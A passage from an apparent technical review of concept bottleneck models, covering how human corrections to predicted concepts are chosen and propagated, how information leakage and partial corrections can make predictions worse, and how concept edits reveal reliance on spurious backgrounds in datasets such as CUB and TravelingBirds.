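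A different approach ranks concepts by how much they contribute to the current prediction. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a set of small decision trees to imitate the label predictor. Each path through a tree tests up to three concepts together, such as "long legs" and "water background". For a given image, the program picks, from the paths the image follows, those whose contributions differ most between classes. The person then checks the concepts on those paths.

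Shen and colleagues compared this ranking with a random order and with a simpler ranking based on each concept's weight multiplied by its predicted value. When they used each one to choose which concepts to correct for the same linear label predictor, the tree-based ranking raised accuracy much more than the simpler one. They also replaced the linear predictor with the trees. On CUB, the trees started at 75.9% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for the linear predictor, but overtook it after three rounds of corrections. On TravelingBirds, a version of CUB whose backgrounds change between training and testing, the trees needed seven rounds to match the accuracy the linear predictor reached after 30.

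A round can include three concepts, so there can be more corrections than rounds. The second comparison changes the form of the corrected values as well as the choice of questions, because the trees accept zeros and ones directly while the linear predictor needs the percentile values described earlier. The first comparison is therefore better evidence for the ranking itself. Shen and colleagues also tested a small set of misclassified news articles and restaurant reviews, where ranking by weight times value did worse than choosing at random.

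A model can also learn which concept a person should check next, as the intervention-aware models of Espinosa Zarlenga, Collins and colleagues do from simulated corrections during training. Such a policy could in principle learn that the detector is often confidently wrong about a particular concept, which the uncertainty rule can't do.

### Letting one answer update related concepts

Birds with a black crown often have a black throat, but in an ordinary CBM, a person who corrects "black crown" may still have to correct "black throat" separately. Several newer models use such correlations to revise the concepts that the person did not correct.

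Energy-based models do this by searching for the combination of concepts and label that fits best. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained three networks to score how badly things fit together, with lower scores meaning a better fit. The total score, or energy, is

$$E(x, c, y) = E_{\text{class}}(x, y) + \lambda_c\, E_{\text{concept}}(x, c) + \lambda_g\, E_{\text{global}}(c, y).$$

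The three terms compare the image with the label, the image with the concepts, and the concepts with the label. If a person corrects "yellow breast", the program keeps that value constant and searches for the label and other concept values that give the lowest sum of the three terms. "Yellow belly" may change as a result, because species with a yellow breast often have a yellow belly too.

This made the concepts much more accurate. Even before any correction, the model got all 112 concepts right on 71.3% of CUB images, compared with 39.6% for a concept embedding model. It also had the highest concept accuracy at every level of correction. But once people supplied corrections, its label accuracy was lower than that of an ordinary CBM or a concept embedding model. Xu and colleagues explain that in those models the label depends more strictly on the concepts. Their own model's label responds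 less to corrections because the formula includes a term, $E_{\text{class}}$, that links the image directly to the label and isn't changed by a correction.

Stochastic CBMs learn how the concepts vary together. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues introduced them in 2024. For each image, the model predicts an average logit $\mu_i$ for every concept and a covariance $\Sigma_{ij}$ for every pair, which measures how strongly two logits tend to rise and fall together. If a correction moves the logit of concept $j$ to $z_j$, the average for concept $i$ becomes

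$$\mu_i + \frac{\Sigma_{ij}}{\Sigma_{jj}}\,(z_j - \mu_j).$$

Suppose a person corrects "black crown", raising its logit from −1 to 2. If the variance of that logit is 2 and its covariance with the logit for "black throat" is 1, the throat logit rises by half as much, or 1.5. If the throat logit started at −0.5, it is now 1, and the probability of a black throat has gone from 0.38 to 0.73, although the person corrected only the crown.

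A person's "yes" doesn't determine the corrected concept's logit, so the program has to choose one, and the result depends on that choice. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, argues that this choice can change the predictions for related concepts too much, especially when the corrected concept was very uncertain. Park's alternative describes each image as a mixture of typical concept profiles. An answer changes how likely each profile is, and the program then predicts the remaining concepts from the new mixture.

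A small example shows the calculation. Take two profiles that are equally likely at first:

| Profile | Probability of black crown | Probability of black throat | Weight before | Weight after "black crown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark bird | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Pale bird | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The program computes the new weights with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each old weight by the probability of a black crown under that profile, which gives 0.45 and 0.05, then rescales these to 0.9 and 0.1 so that they add up to 1. The answer raises the probability of a black throat from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. This update doesn't require a logit for "yes" or a search.

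Concept realignment is simpler to add to an existing model. Singhi and colleagues trained a small extra network that takes all the concept values, including any corrections, and revises the ones nobody has corrected. It is trained on the same concept labels as the CBM, and the original model can stay unchanged. The revised values also affect which concept the uncertainty rule selects for correction next, and Singhi and colleagues found that this accounted for much of the benefit. For example, once the revised values leave little uncertainty about the throat, the rule selects a different concept.

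With realignment, a sequential CBM reached 93.9% accuracy on CUB after about 16 groups of concepts were corrected, rather than the 24 needed without it. Correcting all 28 groups gave the same accuracy. On Animals with Attributes 2, the model reached 98% after 12 corrections instead of 19. Realignment helped less on CelebA, where accuracy stayed below 38% even with all eight concepts corrected. If $f$ doesn't receive enough information to predict the label, no choice of which concepts to correct can raise accuracy past such a limit.

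On CUB, switching from sequential to independent training improved accuracy more than realignment did. Singhi and colleagues used the same detector for their sequential and independent CBMs, so only $f$ differed. They measured each model by the area under its accuracy curve, which is larger when accuracy is high throughout the corrections. Realignment raised the sequential model's area from 2,461 to 2,511. The independent model scored 2,653 without realignment and 2,678 with it. Training $f$ on annotated concept values, as in the independent model, therefore raised the area almost four times as much as realigning the sequential model did. On the other two datasets, the choice between these training methods mattered much less.

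### Accuracy at equal numbers of corrections

Many of these results use different models and count corrections in different units, so five corrections in one experiment may not be equivalent to five in another. Park compared three models on CUB under the same conditions. Each correction set one concept, not a group, in the order given by the uncertainty rule. The baseline was a hard CBM, which gives $f$ only zeros and ones and treats the concepts separately.

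| Model | No corrections | Five corrections | Average over all corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 67.3% | 76.8% | 96.0% |
| Stochastic CBM | 69.9% | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Latent class CBM | 72.4% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

After five corrections, the latent class model was 20 percentage points ahead of the hard CBM, and only about five of those points came from its higher starting accuracy. The averages in the last column are much closer because they cover all 112 concepts, and every model does well once it has been given most of the answers. The middle column is more useful for a person who has time to answer only a few questions.

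CUB suits this method unusually well because its species-level labels contain at most 200 different combinations of concepts, so a few corrections can rule out most species. Park tried models with up to 200 profiles and used the concept labels to set the profiles' starting values. The trained profiles did not match species exactly; one covered several all-black birds, including blackbirds and a crow. But the species-level labels still make it much easier to infer one concept from another than if labels could differ between birds of the same species.

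The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, where both the concept labels and the corrections came from CLIP. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged over the series of corrections was 81.9% for the hard CBM, 83.0% for the stochastic CBM and 84.5% for the latent class model. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 45.2%, 48.5% and 51.0%. These results measure how well a model uses CLIP's answers, and not necessarily how well it would use a person's.

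Choosing good questions still matters when a model updates related concepts. Park's stochastic CBM reached these accuracies after five corrections:

| Rule for choosing the concept | CUB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 67.4% |
| Most uncertain concept | 87.9% | 71.4% |
| Expected information gain | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Neither rule for choosing corrections was best on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the model was about 71% accurate without corrections. Five random corrections lowered its accuracy, and five chosen by uncertainty barely changed it. Park attributes the early losses to the way the stochastic model adjusts related concepts. The latent class model's accuracy rose steadily under the uncertainty rule.

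Park also added profiles to a concept embedding model, so an answer about one concept changes the mixture of vectors for others. On CUB, average accuracy over the series of corrections rose from 87.5% to 99.3%. The original embedding model was easy to improve because Park trained it without the random concept swaps that made such models respond well to corrections in earlier work. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 79.1% to 87.2%.

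Profiles and covariances can only pass on information about the named concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) extends the stochastic approach to incomplete concept sets. Its model adds a residual channel of extra units and learns how they vary with the concepts. When a person corrects a concept, the model also updates the extra units, using the same kind of formula that updated "black throat".

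On a version of CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts, the stochastic CBM with extra units had an accuracy of 68.2% before corrections, compared with 64.8% for a concept embedding model and 49.0% for a stochastic CBM without the extra units. It also beat the embedding model when the oracle corrected only a few concepts. With all 22 corrected, its accuracy exceeded 90%, close to the embedding model's. A linear classifier that received only the 22 true values reached 84.9%, so the extra units supplied information that the concepts lacked.

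How well a model with extra units responds to corrections depends on its training. Marcou and colleagues penalized the model during training for predicting the wrong label after simulated corrections to all the concepts. Without this penalty, a model with 20 extra units still responded to corrections, but one with 500 hardly responded, even though its concept values improved about as much. With the penalty, both models responded strongly.

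## Why can a correct concept value make the prediction worse?

Crows and starlings both have black wings. Suppose a CBM has to tell the two apart, and "black wing" is its only concept. The detector gives crows a value of 0.9 and starlings, whose plumage is glossy and speckled, a value of 0.6. During training, $f$ learns to predict "crow" above 0.75 and "starling" below it, and it classifies every bird correctly. If a person then sees that a starling's wing is black and sets the value to 1, the model predicts "crow". If the person does this for every photograph and half the birds are starlings, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although every value the person set was correct.

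The true value of "black wing" is the same for both species, so it can't separate them. The gap between 0.6 and 0.9 could, and the corrections erased it. This is leakage: the predicted values carried information beyond the concept itself, and $f$ used it. In symbols, concept $i$ leaks information about the label if

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the crows and starlings, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, defined a score for this kind of leakage and another for the extra information that predicted concepts carry about each other.

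An independently trained $f$ would not have learned the 0.75 threshold, because its training data would have contained a 1 for every bird. Sequential training exposes $f$ to the gap, and joint training with a low concept weight $\lambda$ can also widen it. This is probably why corrections slightly raised the error of one of Koh and colleagues' jointly trained x-ray models. They had lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01, and the model's concept values matched the radiologists' findings less well.

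### A missing foot shape

Real datasets make it hard to find out why a correction failed, because nobody knows the true rule that links concepts to labels. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they chose the rule themselves. It contains cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents, which differ in their body parts. There are 7,680 possible robots, each available in many colour schemes that have nothing to do with the type. The rule gives each robot a score:

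$$6n + 8 \times \text{pointy feet} - 3 \times \text{knees} - 2 \times \text{elbows} - 16.5$$

Here $n$ is the number of these five features the robot has: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. A positive score makes the robot a Glorp and a negative score makes it a Drent, with some randomness when the score is close to zero. For example, a robot with three of the five features, flat feet, no knees and no elbows scores 1.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp. The same robot with knees scores −1.5 and is almost certainly a Drent.

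The models receive images of only 32 × 32 pixels, in which the knees are so hard to see that the detector does no better than chance on them. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat. The 3,800 training robots have only six of these shapes, while the 10,000 test robots have all ten in equal proportion.

Skirzyński and colleagues compared two concept lists. The first has the seven true concepts, including whether the feet are pointy. The second has twelve concepts that annotators might write down after looking at the training robots, including a separate one for each of the six foot shapes they saw. Neither list includes elbows. The rule implies that even an ideal label predictor given all seven true values would be right only about 93% of the time.

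The program asked about a robot only if it estimated a chance of more than 20% that the answers would change the predicted type. An oracle then supplied the true values:

| Concept list | No corrections | Up to one concept | Up to three | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven true concepts | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Twelve concepts from the training robots | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |

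A standard network without concepts reached 88%. With the true concepts, the CBM started below that and ended four percentage points above it after corrections. One correction per robot produced nearly all of the gain. With the twelve-concept list, the CBM stayed about two points below the standard network even after every correction.

The shortfall comes from the 40% of test robots whose foot shape never appeared in training. All six foot concepts are false for these robots, so setting them to "absent" is correct. But these six values don't indicate whether the feet are pointy, which is worth eight points in the rule. After all the corrections, the CBM was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. With the seven true concepts, it scored 91% and 93%, respectively.

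Models that give $f$ more than the listed concepts could in principle recover the missing foot shape. A concept embedding model did encode it, since a probe trained on robots with the new foot shapes could tell pointy feet from flat ones in the embeddings with 99% accuracy. However, probes trained on robots with the familiar shapes were only 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones, depending on the training run. The information was therefore in a form that $f$ had no chance to learn, and the embedding model performed about as well as the standard network.

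The energy-based model of Xu and colleagues lost accuracy for a different reason. It predicts the label from the image until somebody intervenes, and from the concepts afterwards. With the seven true concepts, its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.0% after one correction per robot, because it stopped predicting from the image while most of the other concept values still came from the detector. After the oracle corrected all the concepts, accuracy rose to 91.0%.

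### The concept that most needs correcting

A person's answer helps most with knees, because they matter to the label and the detector can't recognise them. Skirzyński and colleagues showed this by constraining the label predictor, $f$. Developers sometimes fix the sign of a weight to match expert knowledge, and in this case the constraint was that knees could never count against a robot being a Glorp. The true weight is negative, so the nearest permitted value was zero, and knees had no effect on the output of $f$.

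The constraint made corrections less useful. Correcting every concept raised accuracy by only one to two percentage points, compared with about eight for the unconstrained model, which was the more accurate of the two after corrections. This drawback is hard to see without testing corrections. On the training data, the constraint lowered the label predictor's accuracy only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and before corrections it made the whole model more accurate, because $f$ no longer received the detector's random guesses about knees. A developer who tests the models only without corrections would therefore choose the constrained model.

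Mistakes on the same concept, knees, explain why two equally accurate helpers can differ in usefulness. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert who answers each question correctly 80% of the time with a language model that also got about 80% of the answers right. Across the seven-concept and twelve-concept lists combined, the expert's answers achieved 42% of the gain from perfect answers, while the language model's achieved only 11%. With the seven true concepts alone, the language model's answers slightly lowered the CBM's accuracy. Its mistakes were concentrated on knees, where it was right half the time. When the researchers swapped only the two helpers' answers about knees, the results swapped too.

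### When a model's own answers hurt it

Correcting machine-made concepts to their true values made predictions much less accurate. Skirzyński and colleagues used the label-free kind of CBM introduced by Oikarinen and colleagues. They tested it with the twelve-concept list labelled by CLIP, a list written by a language model, and a list of single words ranked by CLIP. With CLIP's labels, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 60.8% after one correction per robot, and to 53.6% after all the corrections, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It fell from 72.7% to 64.1% with the language model's list, and from 74.2% to 68.4% with the single words.

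To find out whether the supplied values were to blame, the researchers repeated the interventions with the model's own answers. If the detector had given a concept a probability of 0.6, the program rounded it up and entered "present". This tells the model nothing it had not already predicted. For the starling, it would have the same effect as the person's correction: 0.6 becomes 1, and the answer changes to "crow". The table gives the change in a CBM's accuracy on the robots where the program intervened, averaged over the three correction budgets:

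| Concepts | True values | The model's own rounded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Seven true concepts | +25.4 points | 0.0 |
| Twelve concepts, true labels | +27.7 | 0.0 |
| Twelve concepts, CLIP's labels | −14.7 | −11.3 |
| Language model's list | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words | −5.2 | −5.2 |

With machine-made concepts, replacing the detector's output with the model's own answers harmed predictions about as much as replacing it with the true ones. Most of the harm therefore came from overwriting the output, whatever the new value was. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models depend on leakage.

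That is probably right, but the test can't fully separate leakage from a second effect. The label-free CBM has no natural value for "present", so the program uses the percentile method described earlier. This overwrite erases fine differences between images and gives $f$ combinations of extreme values that were rare in training, and either change could lower accuracy.

The pattern also appeared on real images. Derm7pt contains skin-lesion photographs that clinicians annotated for seven visual signs of melanoma. A CBM trained on these annotations improved from 69.0% to 83.8% when the oracle corrected every concept. A label-free CBM started at 69.7%, dropped to 60.0% after two corrections, and returned to 68.8% once every concept was corrected. On 25 species from CUB, the label-free CBM was initially far more accurate than the one with human annotations, at 84.8% versus 39.6%. Correcting every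 concept lowered the label-free model's accuracy to 44.5% and raised the other's to 70.6%. The CUB figures come from a single training run, but the difference is very large.

Leakage scores alone would not have been an adequate warning. On the twelve-concept robot list, the energy-based model had almost no leakage by the two measures of Parisini and colleagues, because it predicted the label directly from the image and its concept values did not have to carry extra information.

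### Removing the extra information

The simplest remedy is to round every concept value before $f$ receives it. The value for black wing is then 1 for both crows and starlings, so confirming a black wing changes nothing. But the model can no longer tell the two species apart. In the CUB experiments of *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, a jointly trained CBM scored 65.0% with rounding and 70.8% without it.

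*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the way CBMs are trained. The training penalty requires each unit to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. In the extreme, a single unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the penalty. On this view, the name "bottleneck" is misleading because the design limits how many numbers reach $f$ but not what information they contain.

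One test of what information concept units retain used simple computer-rendered scenes, where the label was an object's shape and didn't depend on the scene's orientation. A CBM didn't need orientation to predict the label, yet its concept units still removed about 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, beyond what the true concept values would have removed. For a concept embedding model, the figure was 41%.

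Their alternative, the minimal CBM, adds a penalty on $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information that unit $Z_j$ carries about the image beyond its concept. In practice, the penalty is a squared distance from a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This pulls crows and starlings towards the same value. When a person answers "present", the program sets the unit to that value too, so it no longer has to pick a percentile. With this penalty, the information about orientation disappeared.

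On CUB and CIFAR-10, Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase the error of an ordinary CBM. Minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty benefited most from corrections. On Animals with Attributes 2, where all the models retained little extra information, corrections worked almost equally well for all of them. This supports leakage as the cause, because minimal CBMs had little advantage where there was little leakage to remove.

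The penalty's effect on accuracy depends on how much information the concepts carry about the label. On CUB, with only part of the attributes as concepts, accuracy before corrections was 77.6% for an ordinary CBM, 78.3% with a weak penalty and 73.5% with a strong one. On the rendered scenes, the remaining concepts carried little information about the shape, and accuracy fell from 100% for the ordinary CBM to about 30% under the strong penalty. In Almudévar and colleagues' view, the ordinary CBM's 100% depended on information that the concepts don't account for, so they don't regard such a drop as a defect.

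*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* applies a similar idea to the concept layer as a whole. It rewards concepts for being informative about the label and penalises them for being informative about the image, through the objective

$$I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) - \beta\, I(X; C),$$

where $Z$ is the network's internal representation, from which it computes the concepts $C$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. On CUB, this raised the accuracy of the jointly trained CBM with unrounded values from 70.8% to almost 73%. It also lowered a measure of the impurity in individual concepts from 4.7 to 2.0. Without the penalty, accuracy dipped midway through a series of random corrections. With it, accuracy rose at every step.

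The penalty couldn't make up for missing concepts, however. When the researchers removed the half of the concepts that best predicted the label, the impurity score rose to 16.3 without the penalty and was still 13.2 with it. A shorter list creates a stronger training incentive to encode information in the remaining concepts that goes beyond what each one is meant to represent.

### The case for keeping it

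*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) starts from that problem. Concept lists for real tasks are nearly always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can name every relevant feature in advance. If the named concepts don't determine the label, a model needs leakage to be accurate.

In an experiment on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts, an independently trained CBM, which has very little leakage, reached 47.6% accuracy before corrections. A model with the same 22 concepts and a residual channel of 500 extra units reached 73.3%. The model with the residual channel detected the concepts about as well as the CBM and stayed more accurate as the oracle corrected them.

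Corrections usually have little effect on a model with so large a residual channel. This one responded to them because of the training penalty that Marcou and colleagues also used, the full-correction loss. It is the label error after the program sets every concept to its true value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big) \,\big].$$

Since $f$ always receives the true concept values in this term, the extra units need to supply only what the concepts lack. The detector could in theory still copy each concept into the extra units, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that neural networks tend to learn the simpler solution, which is to read each concept from the place where the correction arrives. This is a hypothesis, but one experiment supports it. Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 units of an ordinary network with true concept values in this training term,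 but never trained those units to predict the concepts. The units learned to predict them anyway, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81, and the network responded to corrections.

From this follows a definition of benign leakage, which has two conditions. Sufficiency requires the extra information $R$ to contain everything in the image that matters to the label and that the concepts leave out:

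$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

Localisation requires all the information a concept gives about the label to be in the part of the representation that an intervention changes. In the crow example, the same number must encode both that the wing is black and the bird's species, so overwriting it destroys both pieces of information. If a separate unit held the species information, a person could correct the wing value without changing that unit.

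Espinosa Zarlenga also disputes that leakage makes a model harder to understand. In the 500-unit model, about 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were the same as in the CBM without the extra units. Two CBMs without the extra units, from different training runs, shared about 4.5. But this comparison ignores the hundreds of smaller weights, which can add up. The concepts both models shared don't explain the 26-percentage-point gain in accuracy, so a person who reads only the 22 concept values misses a large part of the reason for the prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage explains no more of the label and predicts it much less well. On safety, Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can make corrections fail on images unlike the training data and can make it easier for $f$ to exploit spurious features, but treats the second problem as a weakness of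 neural networks in general.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, an additional unit for label-relevant information outside the concepts, so that the concept units need not encode it. This unit would be very close to a residual channel that satisfies Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions. The camps still disagree about whether a model should be allowed to use information that nobody has named.

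### How a true value can scramble the rest

Even cleanly separated information can turn a correction into a mistake. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, proved this with Espinosa Zarlenga among the co-authors. They define intervention harm as the rise in average prediction error caused by setting concepts to their true values. For a set $S$ of corrected concepts,

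$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the average error after the corrections and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ the average error without any. The other concepts and the residual channel keep their values. Correcting $S$ is harmful if $\eta(S)$ is above zero.

Their proof uses a small construction, illustrated here with an invented knee scale. Suppose the severity grade is 1 point for a bone spur plus 3 points for a narrowed joint space, and that only the spur is on the concept list. The model has one extra unit, which records whether the narrowing *differs* from the detected spur value, rather than recording the narrowing directly. The unit is 0 if both are present or both absent, and 1 otherwise. Without an intervention, $f$ can recover the narrowing perfectly by comparing this unit with the detected spur value.

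Now take a patient with a spur and no narrowing, whose true grade is 1. The detector misses the spur, and a radiologist corrects it:

| | Spur value | Extra unit | Narrowing, as $f$ infers it | Predicted grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 0 | absent | 0 |
| After the correction | 1 | 0 | present | 4 |

The correction increases the prediction's error from 1 to 3. The extra unit encodes narrowing relative to the detected spur value, including any mistake in that value. The correction changes the spur value but not the extra unit, so $f$ decodes a narrowing that isn't there.

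If the detector gets the spur wrong in 5% of patients, the average squared error rises from 0.05 to 0.45, a harm of 0.4. A larger weight on the narrowing increases the harm without limit. Localisation holds exactly in this construction, and sufficiency comes arbitrarily close to holding if the detector makes few enough mistakes. By the theorem, setting a concept to its true value can do any amount of harm, however close a model comes to meeting the two conditions.

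Espinosa Zarlenga did not claim that the conditions guarantee useful corrections, since $f$ must also learn to use the concepts properly. The theorem shows that closely meeting the conditions does not limit the damage a correction can do. It doesn't show how often training produces a code that allows this damage. If a unit had recorded the narrowing directly, the model would have predicted the right grade after the correction, which the full-correction loss rewards.

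### Stopping partway

A person with a list of 50 concepts will usually correct only a few, and the full-correction loss does not account for partial correction. A model can be reliable once every concept is right and still make wrong predictions when only some have been corrected.

This can happen even without leakage. Suppose the detector in the earlier toy waterbird classifier gives "water background" a value of 1 because of mist between the trees, and again gives the bird's shadowed feet 0.2 and its beak 0.6. The score is 0.4 + 0.6 + 3 − 2.5 = 1.5, so the model correctly answers "waterbird", because the background value that is too high makes up for the feet value that is too low. If a person corrects only the background, to 0, the score drops to −1.5 and the answer becomes "landbird". Correcting the feet to 1 as well raises the score to 0.1, and the answer is "waterbird" again.

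Verghese and colleagues use "partial harm" for a rise in average error after some of the corrections, and "endpoint harm" for a rise after all of them. They first studied both on artificial data in which the label depended on five known concepts and between 2 and 15 hidden ones. Five known concepts were few enough to test all 32 combinations of corrected concepts and all 120 orders of correcting them. In models without special training, 84% of the orders caused harm at some point. The more the label depended on the hidden concepts, the more orders were harmful and the worse the endpoint harm became.

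The full-correction loss removed the endpoint harm but left partial harm. Verghese and colleagues therefore added a monotonicity penalty. During training, the program picks a random set $S$ of concepts to correct and then one more concept, $i$. It compares the errors before and after the additional correction, and penalises any increase:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\big],$$

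where $\ell_S$ is the prediction error on one image after the corrections in $S$. A model could avoid this penalty by distorting its concept predictions, so the penalty can adjust only $f$ and the residual channel. On the artificial data, adding it to the full-correction loss cut the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. The penalty was less effective against endpoint harm on its own, so the two terms work best together.

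They then drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts each for CUB, which varied in how much they left unexplained about the species, and trained three models with residual channels on each list. For every model, they corrected the concepts in the same 512 random orders. Again, less complete lists were associated with more harm.

Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 in the model trained without either extra term, but lowered it by 0.0019 in the model trained with the full-correction loss. Comparing only the losses before and after all the corrections would therefore not reveal a problem in the second model, but 91.2% of its sampled paths contained a harmful intermediate state. The monotonicity penalty reduced that share to 51.4%. Accuracy before corrections was about 78% for all three models, so the extra terms barely affected it, although concept predictions were slightly less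 accurate with them.

The 91.2% includes every path on which the average loss rises above its starting level at any point, however slightly. With the full-correction loss alone, the largest rise averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the endpoint harm in the untreated models, and the monotonicity penalty reduced it to 0.0004. The harm was therefore widespread but small on average, though it can be much larger for individual images, such as the misty waterbird.

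Averages can also hide correction orders that make the prediction worse. The steady rise in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, for example, is an average over random orders, so the results for some orders may still have dipped. People also don't correct concepts at random. A program that asks about the most uncertain concept first would follow particular orders, which could be less or more harmful than the typical one. Verghese and colleagues leave studying the harm under such rules to future work.

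## What can changing a concept reveal about reliance on spurious features?

Suppose the toy waterbird classifier receives a photograph of a landbird flying over a lake. The detector gives "webbed feet" 0.1, "hooked beak" 0.4 and "water background" 1. The score is 0.2 + 0.4 + 3 − 2.5 = 1.1, so the model predicts "waterbird" with a probability of 0.75. The bird has neither webbed feet nor a hooked beak, so an oracle can correct both values to 0, but it has to leave "water background" at 1 because the photograph does show a lake.

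| Edit | Webbed feet | Hooked beak | Water background | Score | Probability of waterbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Correct the feet and beak | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| What-if change: no water | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | −1.9 | 0.13 |

Only the what-if change flips the label, and it gives the water concept a value that is false for the photograph. When water is set to 1, the score can't fall below 0.5, so this model calls every bird over water a waterbird. Setting concepts to their true values therefore can't correct the label for a landbird over a lake.

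A user who has corrected every concept and still gets the wrong label can infer that the fault is in $f$ or in the concept list. Often, though, a correction fixes the label, so the user has no reason to look further. For example, correcting the feet concept for the waterbird in the forest fixed the label but left the weight on water at 3.

If $f$ is linear, you can read the concept's weight without making an edit. A what-if change also shows whether that weight decides the label for a particular image. If $f$ has several layers, there is no single weight to read, so what-if changes are the more direct test. In both cases, a flipped label doesn't show that the concept is spurious. Setting "webbed feet" to 0 can also flip the label of a real waterbird, even though webbed feet are a legitimate reason for that label. A person has to decide which concepts the label should depend on.

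### Three places where the background can act

In the landbird example, the background is a named concept that $f$ uses. The background could also affect how the detector predicts other concepts. Most webbed feet in the training photographs are near water, so the detector may learn to treat a lake as evidence of webbed feet. Even without a named concept for the background, information about it can reach $f$ through leakage or a residual channel.

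A what-if change to "water background" tests only the first of these. Suppose the lake also leads the detector to give the landbird's feet 0.9 and its beak 0.8. The score is now 3.1. Setting the water to 0 lowers it to 0.1, and the model still predicts "waterbird", with a probability of 0.52. A user might conclude that the water didn't decide the label. But replacing the lake in the photograph with a forest might return the feet and beak to 0.1 and 0.4, and the probability would then drop to 0.13. The concept edit bypasses the detector, so it can't undo the lake's effect on the feet and beak values.

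| Where the background acts | What a concept edit shows | What it misses | A test that could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a named concept used by $f$ | How the label responds to that concept | Whether the detector's value for water depends on water | A what-if change |
| As a cue inside the detector for another concept | How the label responds to the other concept | Why the detector gave that value | Change the background in the image and compare the concept values |
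| In leakage or a residual channel | At most, a label that responds less than expected | What the extra information is | Change the image and check whether the label changes more than the concept values can explain |

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, ran tests of the last kind on concept embedding models, which give $f$ a vector for each concept. A linear classifier given only the model's concept probabilities predicted the species with 69.7% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the model itself. The same kind of classifier reached 75.0% when given the full vectors, so most of the missing information was in the vectors. They then blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, but the concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average, so a user watching the concept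 values would have had little sign that anything had happened.

Ordinary CBMs can also carry unnamed information. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee x-ray models that had just one of the ten findings as a concept. A predictor given the finding's true value had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the finding, while the jointly trained CBMs had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50. The number labelled with the finding evidently carried much more information than the finding itself. If some of that extra information had been spurious, a what-if change would have altered it along with the finding, and nobody could have told which of the two changed the grade.

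### What happens when the backgrounds change

The best-known evidence about spurious cues in the concept detector comes from an experiment without interventions. Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds in the same way as Waterbirds, by pasting CUB birds onto new scenes. In the training set, each species had its own category of scene, such as forest paths. For the test set, they shuffled the categories, so that a cuckoo that had always appeared on forest paths now appeared in coffee shops. A model that had learned to recognise species by their backgrounds would do badly on this test set.

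| Model | Species errors, CUB | Species errors, TravelingBirds | Concept errors, CUB | Concept errors, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

Koh and colleagues attribute the CBMs' advantage to the fact that species share concepts. Many species have black wings, and each species has its own background, so black wings are less closely tied to any one background than a species is. They also stress that the advantage depends on the choice of concepts and the kind of shift. If every bird with a certain bill shape had appeared on a beach, the detector for that shape could have learned to recognize the beach instead.

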